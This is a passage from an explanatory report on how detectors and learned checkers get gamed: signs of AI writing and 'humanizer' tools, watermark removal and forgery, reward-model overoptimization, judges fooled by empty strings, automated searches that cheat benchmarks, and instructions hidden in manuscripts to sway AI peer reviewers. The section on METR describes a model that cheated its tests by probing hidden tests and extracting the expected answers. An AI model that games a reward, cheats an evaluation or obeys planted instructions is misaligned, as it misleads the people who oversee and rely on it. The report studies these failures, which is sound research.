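Humanizer's users don't have to test and adjust their text by hand, as Cutwail's customers did with their spam, because the model can follow the published rule directly. A later version of blader's *Humanizer* lists 29 patterns and adds a second pass, in which the model looks for anything that still sounds artificial. It can also imitate a sample of the user's own writing. Chen's *Humanizer* is installed by default with Hermes Agent, a program from the AI company Nous Research. About 72,000 GitHub users had starred the project by August 2026, according to Claude Marketplaces' *Humanizer* (2026).

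Some of Humanizer's changes improve the text, such as replacing "serves as" with "is", or a closing promise that the future looks bright with a plain ending. Other changes require facts that the model may not have. The early version's main example rewrites several paragraphs of puffery about AI coding tools. The rewrite adds a Google study in which developers worked 55% faster and a quote from an engineer named Mira, whom the writer claims to have interviewed. A model that imitated this example would make things up to avoid sounding vague, which is worse than being vague. The later version replaced it with an example with no studies or interviews.

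Chen's project pages give examples but no test on readers or detectors. The closest evidence is a 2025 experiment by Jenna Russell and colleagues, in which people judged whether each of 300 articles was written by a human or by AI. A program had paraphrased some of the AI articles, and a model had written others after being told to sound human. Five people who often used chatbots for writing judged every article, and their majority verdict was wrong on only one. Wikipedia's guide reports that individual experts in this study caught 90% of the AI text and wrongly flagged 3.3% of the human text, while people who rarely used chatbots did little better than chance.

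Experienced readers evidently notice more than a short list of words, but most readers are less experienced. The guide cites another 2025 study, of German theses, in which people recognised 57% of the AI texts and 64% of the human ones. A list gives less experienced readers something to look for, so they are probably also the easiest to fool by removing the listed signs from a text.

### The fall of "delve"

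The clearest measurement of writers reacting to a published sign of AI writing predates the guide. In March and April 2024, several studies named words that had become suspiciously common in scientific writing since the release of ChatGPT. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (Geng and Trotta, 2025) checked what happened to those words afterwards. It used the abstracts of all 1,294,653 papers posted on the preprint server arXiv between 2018 and 2024 to calculate how often each word appeared per 10,000 abstracts each month.

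Use of "delve" and "showcasing" peaked in the first three months of 2024. From April, the average frequency of words that two of the studies highlighted, including "intricate", "pivotal" and "realm", began to fall. But "significant" and "additionally" kept getting more common, and "is" and "are" kept getting rarer, although Geng and Trotta had pointed out these changes that April.

They offer two reasons for the difference. "Significant" is so common that nobody would suspect an author for using it. Their paper had attracted less attention, with 11 citations by the time they counted, against 87 and 58 for the two studies that had named the words whose use fell. Both reasons are plausible, but the comparison can't separate them because the less publicised words were also more ordinary.

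A change in ChatGPT could also explain the fall. Christoph Leiter and colleagues noticed the same decline and attributed it to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Geng and Trotta reply that a new model would have produced a later drop. This is a good argument against GPT-4o as the cause, but OpenAI had also updated ChatGPT's previous model in April and promised less wordy answers. Researchers could have tested the April update as an explanation by having the March and April models revise the same abstracts and counting the uses of "delve".

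Even if authors were responsible, the counts can't be used to tell whether they deleted "delve" themselves or told the chatbot to avoid it, since both methods can produce the same abstract. Geng and Trotta tested the second method by having GPT-4o-mini revise abstracts with and without an instruction not to use "realm", "pivotal", "intricate" and "showcasing". The instruction made these words rarer but did not eliminate them.

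On Wikipedia, the signs probably change more because the models change than because people edit them out. The site's guide lists 19 typical words for the period up to mid-2024, 12 for the following year, and only four for the year after that. The list for mid-2026 onwards has 13 words, nearly all of them new, such as "dependable" and "quietly". Careful editing is unlikely to explain this turnover, because one of the most common signs in October 2026 was leftover Markdown, the formatting code that chatbots use and Wikipedia doesn't. People who leave that in probably haven't replaced the typical words either.

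Developers may have read the lists too. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would obey users who told it not to use em dashes, which many people by then took as a sign of AI. Wikipedia's guide describes text from the newer GPT-6 as having shorter sentences and more full stops and commas. Keeping a list private would not have protected a defender from these changes, because the writing changed for everyone who used the new model.

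### Signs that kept rising

Many published signs of AI writing have lasted. In *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?*, Kousha and Thelwall (2025) searched the full text of more than 2.4 million open-access papers, mostly biomedical, published between 2021 and July 2025. The share containing "underscore" or its variants rose from about 3% in 2022 to nearly 30% in 2025, although researchers had publicly linked the word to ChatGPT. Kousha and Thelwall suggest that authors leave it in because, unlike "delve", it suits a scientific paper.

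Some of this rise may come from publishing delays, since a paper that appears in 2025 may have been written before anyone warned its author. The figures also don't separate papers that a model wrote from papers that it polished or papers whose authors picked the word up elsewhere. But between 2022 and 2024, the share of papers using "delve" in the title, abstract or keywords rose by 1,360% in Scopus, a large database of research, while the share using the similar word "investigate" rose by only 9%.

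The web as a whole shows a similar mixture. Pew Research Center's *Key words and punctuation favored by AI has spiked* counted several signs of AI writing in 490,000 English web pages. The table shows six-month averages per 10,000 words. "Negative parallelisms" are phrases such as "it's not just a phone, it's a lifestyle".

| Date | Em dashes | 27 listed words | Negative parallelisms |
|---|---|---|---|
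| January 2023 | 5.8 | 11.9 | 0.9 |
| July 2024 | 4.6 | 23.6 | 2.1 |
| January 2025 | 6.3 | 24.8 | 2.5 |
| July 2025 | 8.6 | 28.2 | 2.7 |
| January 2026 | 11.2 | 26.0 | 2.4 |

The use of em dashes more than doubled in the year and a half when they were becoming notorious as a sign of AI writing. The listed words and the parallelisms became slightly less common at the end, but the words had also dipped in 2024 before rising again. As with spam, many people evidently don't know the signs or don't care whether anyone notices them.

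Researchers who only want to estimate how much AI writing there is can avoid the words widely known as signs of it. In *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, Gray (2025) chose 15 words whose use had not declined after such signs were publicised in 2024. Gray then projected how many papers would have used them if their use had kept growing at its fastest rate from before ChatGPT, and compared this with the actual number. For papers with at least two of the eight words that had grown most, the projection for 2024 was 848,699 and the actual count was 1,580,170, a surplus equal to about 12% of all papers that year. A control group of three colour words had a surplus of only 0.6%.

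Gray also points out that underused words are harder to correct for than overused ones. A writer can search for "delve" and delete it, but chatbot text may also contain too few of the words people use constantly, and adding those naturally takes more work.

These methods provide little evidence about any one author. "Significant" appeared in more than 40% of papers in 2023, so finding it in a particular paper doesn't show that AI helped write it. Less conspicuous signs seem to keep working for longer after they are made public, but a defender needs more text to draw any conclusion from them.

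### Detectors without a list

Trained detectors, such as GPTZero and Pangram, learn to tell human writing from AI writing by comparing many examples of both, so writers have no list of forbidden words to consult. Someone who removes every sign in Wikipedia's guide may still leave hundreds of small regularities that a detector can pick up.

Other detectors use language models directly. Binoculars, for example, measures how improbable a text is according to one model, then divides this by how improbable another model's predictions for the same text are according to the first. The division corrects for unusual subjects, which make any text look improbable. A low score suggests that a machine wrote the text.

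Geng and Trotta ran Binoculars on abstracts before and after GPT-4o-mini revised them. The scores hardly differed, though they varied somewhat with the prompt. Because Binoculars had trouble detecting the revised abstracts at all, the test can't show whether banning the four words helped anyone evade it. The revised abstracts were hard to detect because the ideas and much of the wording were still the authors' own.

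Detectors have become better at identifying text that a model wrote from scratch. In 2023 Debora Weber-Wulff and colleagues tested 14 detection tools, and none reached 80% accuracy. In 2025 Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas tested three commercial detectors and an open-source one. One of them, Pangram, almost never flagged human writing as AI or missed AI text, even on passages of 50 words or fewer and on text that "humaniser" software had rewritten to evade detection. It was the only one that could keep false positives to 0.5% without missing much more AI text.

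This suggests that removing familiar signs isn't enough to beat the best trained detector, at least for someone who doesn't test the result. But companies that sell detectors to the public let anyone submit text and see a score, so an evader can have a chatbot rewrite a passage several ways and keep the version that scores best. Publishing the detector's weights would make such tests free and private, as with SpamAssassin, and make it easier to train a model to evade the detector.

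Limiting who can submit text to an AI checker makes it harder to learn what the checker flags. Turnitin, which sells plagiarism software to schools, shows its AI scores to teachers but not to students. Students therefore can't use the scores to test drafts, but an honest student also can't find out in advance that an essay will be flagged.

Detectors also need retraining because new models produce different text. Wikipedia's guide warns that detectors can fail on text from models missing from their training data, and on text with altered wording or spacing. It tells editors not to rely on detectors alone, and a high score is not a valid reason to delete a page under Wikipedia's fast-track procedure.

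### A mark with a secret key

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that the developer of a model adds to its output. In a design that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland published in 2023, the pattern depends on a secret key. Their method starts from the way a language model writes, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, the model gives every candidate a score, and then picks at random, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to win. The watermark adds three steps:

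1. A function combines the key with the previous token to produce a number that looks random.
2. That number divides the vocabulary into a "green" part and a "red" part.
3. The program adds a small bonus to the score of every green token before the model picks.

The division changes with each new previous token, so "river" may be green after "the" and red after "a". A reader sees ordinary prose, but slightly too many of its tokens are green. Someone with the key can recompute the colours and count them, without needing the model. If a text has $T$ tokens, $g$ of them green, and the green part makes up a share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary, the test is

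$$z=\frac{g-\gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}.$$

Suppose half of the vocabulary is green for each token and a text has 200 tokens. A person who doesn't know the key will use about 100 green tokens. If the text has 140, then $z$ is about 5.7, and the chance that an unmarked text scores that high is less than one in 100 million.

Among detectors of AI text, this design comes closest to Kerckhoffs's principle. Its inventors published the method, but the method doesn't reveal which tokens are green. The key doesn't depend on how chatbots or people write, so the developer can replace it, although text marked with the old key must still be tested with that key. Disclosure therefore weakens a watermark much less than it weakens a list of signs, because no part of the list stays secret once it is published. In 2024, after a trial on nearly 20 million responses from its Gemini chatbot, Google DeepMind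 published the method and code for its own text watermark, SynthID-Text.

An evader can weaken a watermark by paraphrasing, without knowing which tokens are green. Replacing a token removes its colour and can also change the colour of the next one. Suppose a paraphrase leaves only a quarter of the pattern in the 200-token text intact. That quarter is still 70% green, but the rest falls back to 50%, giving about 110 green tokens and a $z$ of 1.4. Nearly 10% of unmarked texts would score that high, so the score isn't reliable evidence of a watermark.

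Secrecy protects a watermark less than it protects an encrypted message. A spy who scrambles an encrypted message without the key learns nothing from it, but a student who wants to hide their use of AI only needs to destroy the watermark, which they can do without being able to read it.

Longer text partly makes up for this. If the paraphrased text had 2,000 tokens with the same proportion of green, $z$ would be about 4.5, which is strong evidence again. In a later study, Kirchenbauer and colleagues needed about 800 tokens on average to detect a watermark after people thoroughly paraphrased the text, with a false positive rate of one in 100,000. A watermark may therefore still be detectable in a long report but not in a paragraph.

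Attackers can also learn a watermark's rules from the text it marks. Nikola Jovanović and colleagues at ETH Zurich showed in 2024 that an attacker could query a watermarked model, compare its output with ordinary text, and estimate which tokens the model favoured. The attacker didn't have to recover the key, much as a spammer can find good words without rebuilding the filter. For less than $50, an attacker could remove the watermark or forge it in new text, with an average success rate above 80%. Forgery could make an honest person's writing look like AI output.

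A watermark also works only on text from models that use one. A user can avoid it by switching to a model without a watermark, or by running an open model and turning the watermark off. Short factual answers carry little of the pattern, because a model asked for the capital of France has to write "Paris" whether or not the watermark favours that word.

### Honest writers who match the list

A list of signs of AI writing becomes less fair as people who want to hide their AI use learn it. In Scopus, 0.07% of papers used "delve" in the title, abstract or keywords in 2022, and 1.05% did in 2024. If authors who write without AI kept using the word at the old rate, they wrote about one in 15 of the 2024 papers that contain it. If, hypothetically, people who use AI then learned to avoid the word and 90% of the extra uses disappeared, only 0.17% of papers would contain it, and about 40% of those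 would be by authors who write without AI.

The risk also varies between groups. Kousha and Thelwall found that before ChatGPT, "delve" was already more common in the arts and humanities than in most fields, while only 0.02% of mathematics papers contained it. The word is therefore weaker evidence of AI use in a philosophy paper than in a mathematics paper. In April 2024 Paul Graham, whose work on spam filters is described earlier in this report, remarked publicly on the word "delve" in an email pitching a project. Many Nigerians replied that the word was normal in the formal English they had learned at school.

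A single word can be enough to make a reader suspicious. Blog of the APA's *Do You "Delve"?* (2025) describes its writer's "small, smug satisfaction" at spotting "delve" and concluding that someone had used ChatGPT. Looking for several such words together is safer. Among the full texts Kousha and Thelwall studied, 59% of the papers with "delve" in 2024 also had "underscore", compared with 7% in 2022. But people who write without chatbots may also come to use more of these words, because, as Wikipedia's guide notes, people are starting to pick up chatbots' vocabulary in speech and writing.

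Trained detectors can be just as unfair. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford ran seven of them on 91 essays written by non-native speakers for an English test. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of these essays as AI-generated, but almost none of the essays by American schoolchildren. The detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people with a smaller vocabulary write more predictably. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the test essays, the share flagged fell to 12%.

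Newer detectors make fewer mistakes, but even a low error rate affects many people at a large institution. Vanderbilt University, which switched off Turnitin's AI detector in 2023, calculated that a 1% false positive rate would have wrongly flagged about 750 of the 75,000 papers it had submitted to Turnitin the year before. A watermark would treat non-native speakers the same as everyone else, since nobody's natural style depends on the watermark's key, but it could miss every student who had paraphrased the AI's text.

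Wikipedia's guide warns that false accusations drive away new editors. It lists perfect grammar, formal prose and a mixture of casual and technical language as signs that don't work, and notes that the mixture may reflect youth or neurodivergence. It also suggests evidence that doesn't depend on style, such as whether a passage dates from before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. An editor can also ask the person who added a broken reference how the mistake happened, since someone who made an ordinary error can usually explain it and supply the right link.

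## What changes when the checker is itself a learned model?

Developers of language models have far more output to score than people could read, so they use other models to score it. A learned checker is a trained model that scores or approves another system's output. It is also a reward model if developers use its scores to train a generative model, such as a chatbot.

Developers usually build a reward model from comparisons. People look at pairs of answers and pick the better one, and training adjusts the model until its scores predict their choices. In the standard version, if two answers get the scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the predicted chance that people prefer the first is

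$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}.$$

A lead of one point therefore means a 73% chance, and a lead of three points means 95%.

A language-model judge can work without such training. It is a general model that receives a question, an answer and grading instructions, sometimes with a correct answer, and returns a verdict. Developers use judges to compare models on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and to supply the reward in training.

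Neither kind of learned checker has a rule that its owner could write down. SpamAssassin's score file gives one weight to "dear friend" and another to replica watches. A learned checker has millions or billions of weights, and hardly any of them correspond to a feature that a reader would recognise. Publishing the weights gives outsiders a copy to test in private, but they still have to run it to find out which bad answers it accepts. A judge's instructions are easy to publish, but they describe good answers, not the judge's mistakes. Outsiders find those mistakes by studying the checker's verdicts, which they can also use to train an imitation of it, as happened with Proofpoint's filter.

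### Probing, searching and training

Bad output can get past a learned checker in three ways. A person can probe it, as spammers did with mail filters.

A program can also generate many answers to the same question and keep the one the checker scores highest, which is known as best-of-n sampling. Developers do this to get better answers, and it often works. But the top-scoring answer may be one that the checker overrates, and generating more answers makes it more likely that some are overrated.

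In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a checker scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more common. If the checker overrates something, the model learns to produce it. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that collapsed this way. The model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and contained only openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", with nothing after them. The judge, a 72-billion-parameter model called Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, consistently marked them correct, even though it had the right answer for comparison.

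Nobody in that experiment was trying to fool the judge. Penalties for cheating can deter a person from probing a checker for weaknesses, but they have no effect on an automated search or a training run.

### What a hundred tries can do

Suppose a checker wrongly passes 1% of bad outputs. If every try is independent, the chance that it passes at least one of $n$ bad outputs is

$$1-(1-0.01)^n.$$

If a learned checker wrongly accepts 1% of bad submissions and each try is independent, the chance that at least one gets through is about 10% for 10 tries, 63% for 100, and more than 99% for 500. A low error rate per submission therefore gives little protection against a program that can submit hundreds.

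Real tries are not independent, and the true figure can be much lower or much higher. Suppose the checker accepts any answer on one question in a hundred and never errs on the others. Its average error rate is still 1%, but 100 tries at a randomly chosen question have only a 1% chance of fooling it, because every try after the first gives the same result.

On the other hand, an attacker who finds one weakness can exploit it repeatedly. Zhao and colleagues submitted a single colon as the answer to a set of school arithmetic problems, and the judge LLaMA3-70B-Instruct accepted it on 89% of them. Someone who knows this needs about one try per problem. Attackers also do better when they use each score to choose their next attempt than when they guess blindly, as the spammers' search for good words showed.

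Asking the same judge several times is a natural defence, but it also relies on the judge's errors being independent. If they were, a majority vote of five would cut an error rate of 12.8% to less than 2%. Zhao and colleagues tried five votes while also telling the judge to reason step by step. On the arithmetic problems, the rate at which a 7-billion-parameter judge accepted their empty answers rose from 12.8% to 87.6%. Voting alone can't raise the rate that much, so the instruction to reason must have made this judge worse. The same combination helped the 72-billion-parameter judge on questions from many subjects, cutting its error rate from 51% to 5%. A developer would have to test each judge to know which result to expect.

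### True reward against measured reward

The classic measurements of what happens when a model is optimised against a reward model come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings would have cost too much for the huge number of answers they needed to score, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its score as the true, or "gold", reward. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. Finally, they optimised answers against a smaller model and measured how the gold score changed.

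At first both scores rose. After a certain point the small model's score kept rising while the gold score fell.

The researchers measured the amount of optimisation by how far the answers had moved from those of the original model. Their measure, $d$, is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is $\ln n-(n-1)/n$, and the gain in gold reward closely followed

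$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d).$$

Here $\alpha$ describes how quickly the answers improve at first, and $\beta$ describes how quickly the checker's mistakes reduce that improvement. With the invented values $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, choosing the best of 10 answers gains 0.90 points of true quality, the best of 100 gains 1.18, and the best of about 1,400 gains 1.25. After that the gain shrinks, to 1.16 for the best of 60,000. For reinforcement learning, a curve with $\beta\ln d$ in place of $\beta d$ fitted better.

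Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using at most 1,000 answers per question, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. This makes the formula more convincing than one fitted after all the results were known.

Random error in the checker's scores can't explain why the gold reward falls. Suppose the measured score is the true quality plus unrelated noise, both normally distributed with the same spread. Answers that score 2 points above the mean are then, on average, 1 point better than the mean. Half of the apparent gain is noise, but higher-scoring answers are still better on average. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training examples, the model may keep giving them higher scores even when the extra length no longer helps.

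Larger reward models and more training comparisons delayed the fall in gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. The size of the model that wrote the answers hardly mattered. Versions with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold score at almost the same distance from the original model. A penalty for moving away from the original model worked like stopping early, and it didn't produce better answers at a given distance.

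These results date from the GPT-3 era. The experiments used a reward model in place of people, so they can't show where people's own ratings go wrong. Gao and colleagues also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a checker deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

Some developers now skip the reward model and train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that this doesn't prevent overoptimization. Quality, as judged by GPT-4, followed the same curve Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

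The 2022 experiments left open how much further a developer can optimise after collecting more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, conclude that more data helps, but very slowly. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the limit on the divergence, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\,K\}}.$$

Choosing a good answer is a little like choosing the tallest person from a crowd. The tallest of 100 people is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above average, and the tallest of 10,000 is only about 3.9 above. The developer uses comparisons to find the good answers, so each further point of improvement takes many times more comparisons.

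The researchers tested this with a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold reward and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The predicted curve fitted closely, although a plain logarithm did about as well for the smallest reward model. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\ln M}$, increasing the comparisons from 600 to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40%. Aouad and colleagues also used a model in place of people, so their results have the same limitation as the 2022 results.

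### Judges that accept empty answers

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), by Zheng, Pang and colleagues, describes the best-known attack on language-model judges. They tested a "null model", which returns the same text whatever the question, on three popular benchmarks that used a version of GPT-4 as the judge. One of these, AlpacaEval 2.0, shows the judge two answers to each of 805 requests and has it pick the better one.

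The researchers had ChatGPT write responses containing self-praise or instructions to pick them, but these won less than 1% of comparisons. A response that imitated the layout of the judge's form worked much better. It contained a fake comparison between two blank answers, which the judge apparently evaluated instead of the real one. After the researchers added an opening passage found by automatic search, the null model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 reached 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified entry from a real model. The null model also reached the top scores on the other two benchmarks.

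The winning response was obvious nonsense, so people inspecting the leaderboard would almost certainly have noticed it. The researchers called their experiments a proof of concept and warned that a determined cheat could write something subtler.

After their failed training run, Zhao and colleagues tested ten simpler strings on judges that also had the correct answer. The strings included a blank space, a full stop and "Let's solve this problem step by step." The table shows how often some of these judges accepted the strings, averaged over five sets of questions, and the highest rate for any one string on any one set.

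| Judge | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B-Instruct | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Judge trained for checking answers | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same, with empty answers added to the training data | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The last two rows come from models with only 7 billion parameters. For the final row, the researchers took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled them as incorrect and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples. The extra examples did not make the judge too strict, since its agreement with human graders stayed about the same. But the second-to-last row shows that most of the protection came from ordinary training in checking answers.

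A learned judge's weakness affects training only if the model being trained produces answers that exploit it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) predicted which weakness a model would exploit by multiplying how often the model produced each kind of empty answer by how often the judge accepted it. Their experiments used 256 answers per training step. Suppose 4% of those answers are "Thought process:" and the judge accepts that string 60% of the time, while 0.3% are a lone bracket, which it accepts 90% of the time. The first string earns about six rewards per step and the second fewer than one, so training should reinforce the first, even though the judge accepts the second at a higher rate.

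Researchers trained a small model to solve maths problems against seven judges. In all 12 main runs in which the model began to exploit the judge, it started with the string that had the highest product. This was also the string the judge accepted most readily in only six of those runs. The product predicts only which string the model exploits first, since in some runs the model later switched to another string that the judge accepted more often.

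The model exploited the judge only on hard problems. In this method of training, the model writes eight answers to each problem, and each answer's reward counts relative to the other seven. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of the eight, an accepted answer pushes training with a strength of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

This is about 1.9 on hard problems, where the judges accepted about one answer in five, and about 0.7 on easy ones, where they accepted about two-thirds. Few genuine answers pass on a hard problem, so the model learns much more from an empty answer that passes there than from one that passes on an easy problem.

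### Instructions hidden in papers

Scientists who review papers for journals and conferences sometimes have a chatbot do the work. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported that some authors had hidden instructions for these chatbots in their manuscripts, in white text or tiny type. In *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, Lin (2025) found 18 such papers on arXiv. Ten contained instructions to write a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The other three contained a detailed outline of a glowing review in which every weakness was minor and easy to fix.

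The true number is unknown because an author could put the instruction in the reviewers' version and remove it before posting the paper publicly. The search found only papers that still contained it. Lin found none on four other preprint sites.

It is also unclear how well these instructions worked. Lin cites an earlier experiment in which hidden text raised average review scores from 5.34 to 7.99. But in Lin's own test, hidden instructions had no effect when the user explicitly asked the chatbot for criticism. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) added text of this kind to 50 rejected papers and ran them through several AI review systems. Some systems' scores changed only mildly. But the system with the smallest average change was erratic, with a standard deviation of 2.46 points by one measure, so an author hoping for a lucky result might still find the trick worth trying.

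Some people defended the hidden instructions as traps for reviewers who broke the rules by using AI. Lin rejects this because a real trap wouldn't need to ask for praise and could, for example, tell the chatbot to review a different paper. According to *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), the machine-learning conference ICLR now classifies hidden instructions to language models as research misconduct.

Conference organisers have since used the technique against reviewers. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) put hidden instructions into the papers it sent out in 2026, so that a chatbot would leave subtle traces in any review it wrote. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that the organisers caught 398 reviewers using language models after agreeing not to. The organisers rejected these reviewers' 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, without review.

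The organisers admit that the trap was easy to avoid, and it was public knowledge for almost the whole review period. It probably caught only the most careless reviewers, who gave the file to a chatbot and copied its output. Their reviews, like much of the spam that SpamAssassin's old rules still caught, failed a test that anyone could have learned about. ICML doesn't report how many reviewers read about the trap and avoided it.

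NeurIPS, another large conference, used hidden instructions too. A critic quoted in The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* calls them a "poor mechanism" that leaves the larger problems of peer review unsolved.

### A model that tests its test

The model under test can now do the probing itself. METR, a research organisation, has models attempt software tasks and calculates each model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half of the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need.

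METR (2026) reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, had cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden method instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol's trial submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

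The result depends almost entirely on how these attempts are scored:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, and METR considers its tasks unreliable for measuring horizons near 270 hours. Counting cheating as failure may understate what the model can do, because it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. The first figure also depends on METR having found the cheating, since any it missed would have counted as success.

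This shows that a model can look for weaknesses in a checker while working on a task, without a person's help or further training, although METR's tests are ordinary programs rather than learned checkers. METR thinks the wording of the task and the instructions can affect how often this happens. It also warns that if future models show less of this behaviour, they may have learned to evade detection.

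### When the older pattern carries over

Spam filters, CAPTCHAs and search engines were easiest to game when outsiders could see the verdicts, each attempt took few resources, the features measured differed from what the defender wanted, updates came slowly, and software could search for inputs that passed. Learned checkers often meet all of these conditions, but some conditions matter more than others.

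A developer can hide a checker's verdicts from the public, but not from a model that is trained with those verdicts as its reward. Hiding everything except the verdicts doesn't help much either. The null model's inventors got their main results without using the benchmarks' real questions in their search. In another test, they also assumed that the judge's exact instructions were secret and searched with four reworded versions instead. The resulting text still won 92% of comparisons, adjusted for length, under the real instructions. The judge in this test was a small open model that they could query freely. The 18 manuscripts, by contrast, relied on guesses about what would work, and many used identical wording.

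Making many attempts helps a model find exploits less than the number suggests. A single training run in the experiments of Lyu and colleagues produced 76,800 answers in about five hours on one graphics processor. When the model hadn't been taught any of the 14 kinds of empty answer, only five of the 76,800 were of those kinds, and the model never began to exploit the judge. In the runs where the model did exploit the judge, an empty answer had earned between 234 and 804 rewards before it took hold. The researchers had made this possible by first training the model on data that was about a quarter empty answers. In six later runs they used only 3% to 3.8%, and the model exploited the judge every time. Since they chose empty answers that the judges readily accepted, these results don't show how often the problem arises by accident.

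Some checkers resisted gaming because they rarely accepted wrong answers, at least among these strings. xVerify, a half-billion-parameter model built to check answers, accepted each of the 14 strings on at most 0.4% of problems, and no model trained against it learned to exploit it. Qwen3.8-27B, a newer general model, accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of problems, "True" on 0.4%, and none of the other strings. The researchers calculated that these rates were too low for a model to find the exploit during training, so they didn't train one against it.

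A judge can be highly accurate on ordinary answers and still accept worthless ones. Lyu and colleagues compared a judge with the older model it was developed from. The newer judge scored 97.9% on a standard test, against 93.3% for the older one, but it accepted a lone bracket as the answer on 63% of problems, against 13%. On hard problems, models exploited the newer judge in all three runs and the older one in only one. Rejecting empty answers isn't enough either, since a judge that rejected everything would also do that. Zhao and colleagues found that the smallest Qwen judge accepted the fewest empty answers in its family, but agreed with people only slightly more often than chance.

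Removing the question from the judge's input can also make it harder to fool. When Zhao and colleagues gave the 72-billion-parameter judge only the answer and the reference, its acceptance rate for the ten strings fell from 88% to zero on the arithmetic problems. On a set of general reasoning problems, the rate fell only from 62% to 50%, and judges often need the question on such problems to tell whether an answer is right.

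Many training runs use the same checker from start to finish, so a weakness that the model finds early keeps paying. Gao and colleagues estimated how much a developer would gain by training a new reward model at intervals. If the developer divides the same total distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds, the gold reward rises by

$$\beta\,d\ln k.$$

Four rounds would therefore add about $1.4\beta d$. This untested calculation assumes each new reward model is as good as the last. Repeating the rounds also doesn't remove the part of the loss that comes from random error.

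Retraining has worked well in experiments. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) compared an ordinary judge with one hardened against misleading strings, in ten pairs of training runs on maths problems. The ordinary judge accepted an average of 655 wrong answers per run, while the hardened judge accepted 42. In the run described in detail, the ordinary judge eventually approved gibberish and blank answers. The hardened judge's few remaining mistakes were coherent but incorrect solutions that a tired human marker might also have accepted.

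Blocking a single string helps much less. When Lyu and colleagues added a rule that rejected the first string a model had exploited, the model switched to another one, and the problem started only 10 or 20 steps later in a 300-step training run.

Automated search made the greatest difference for judges that at first seemed safe. The null model's handwritten response had a length-adjusted win rate of only 2.9% when a small Llama model was the judge, and 0.4% with a larger one. Search raised the win rate to about 95% with either judge. Tests that used only handwritten tricks would have suggested that both judges were hard to fool.

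## What should a defender publish and what should it keep secret?

A developer who trains a language model against a learned judge doesn't need to explain the verdicts to the model, but most other defenders judge people, some of whom need to know why a filter blocked their mail or a search engine dropped their site. These defenders can decide separately whether to publish the policy, the features, the weights, the threshold and the individual verdicts, and they can delay publishing some of them.

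### Policy without weights

Google publishes its search policy but keeps its ranking weights private. In November 2026 it opened a hub for its ranking principles, descriptions of its ranking systems and notices of updates (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Search Ranking Hub, New Ranking Principles, Feedback & AI Training Control*). It also began announcing some updates in advance, starting with the December 2026 core update.

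Publishing a general policy gives spammers little new information and shows honest publishers what standard to meet, though not how far their pages fall short of it. Outsiders can check whether search results seem to follow the policy, but when they find a bad result, they can't tell whether the rule is wrong or somebody has gamed it. A site owner appealing a decision can argue that a page meets the policy, but not that the software measured it wrongly. Google's new feedback forms don't allow even this limited appeal, because according to Schwartz, engineers use them to look for systemic problems, not to reconsider individual sites.

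A defender can also publish rough weights. FICO, whose credit scores most large American lenders use, says payment history makes up about 35% of a score, amount owed 30%, length of credit history 15%, and new credit and the mix of credit types 10% each. Borrowers learn that paying on time matters more than opening another kind of account, although they can't calculate their own scores.

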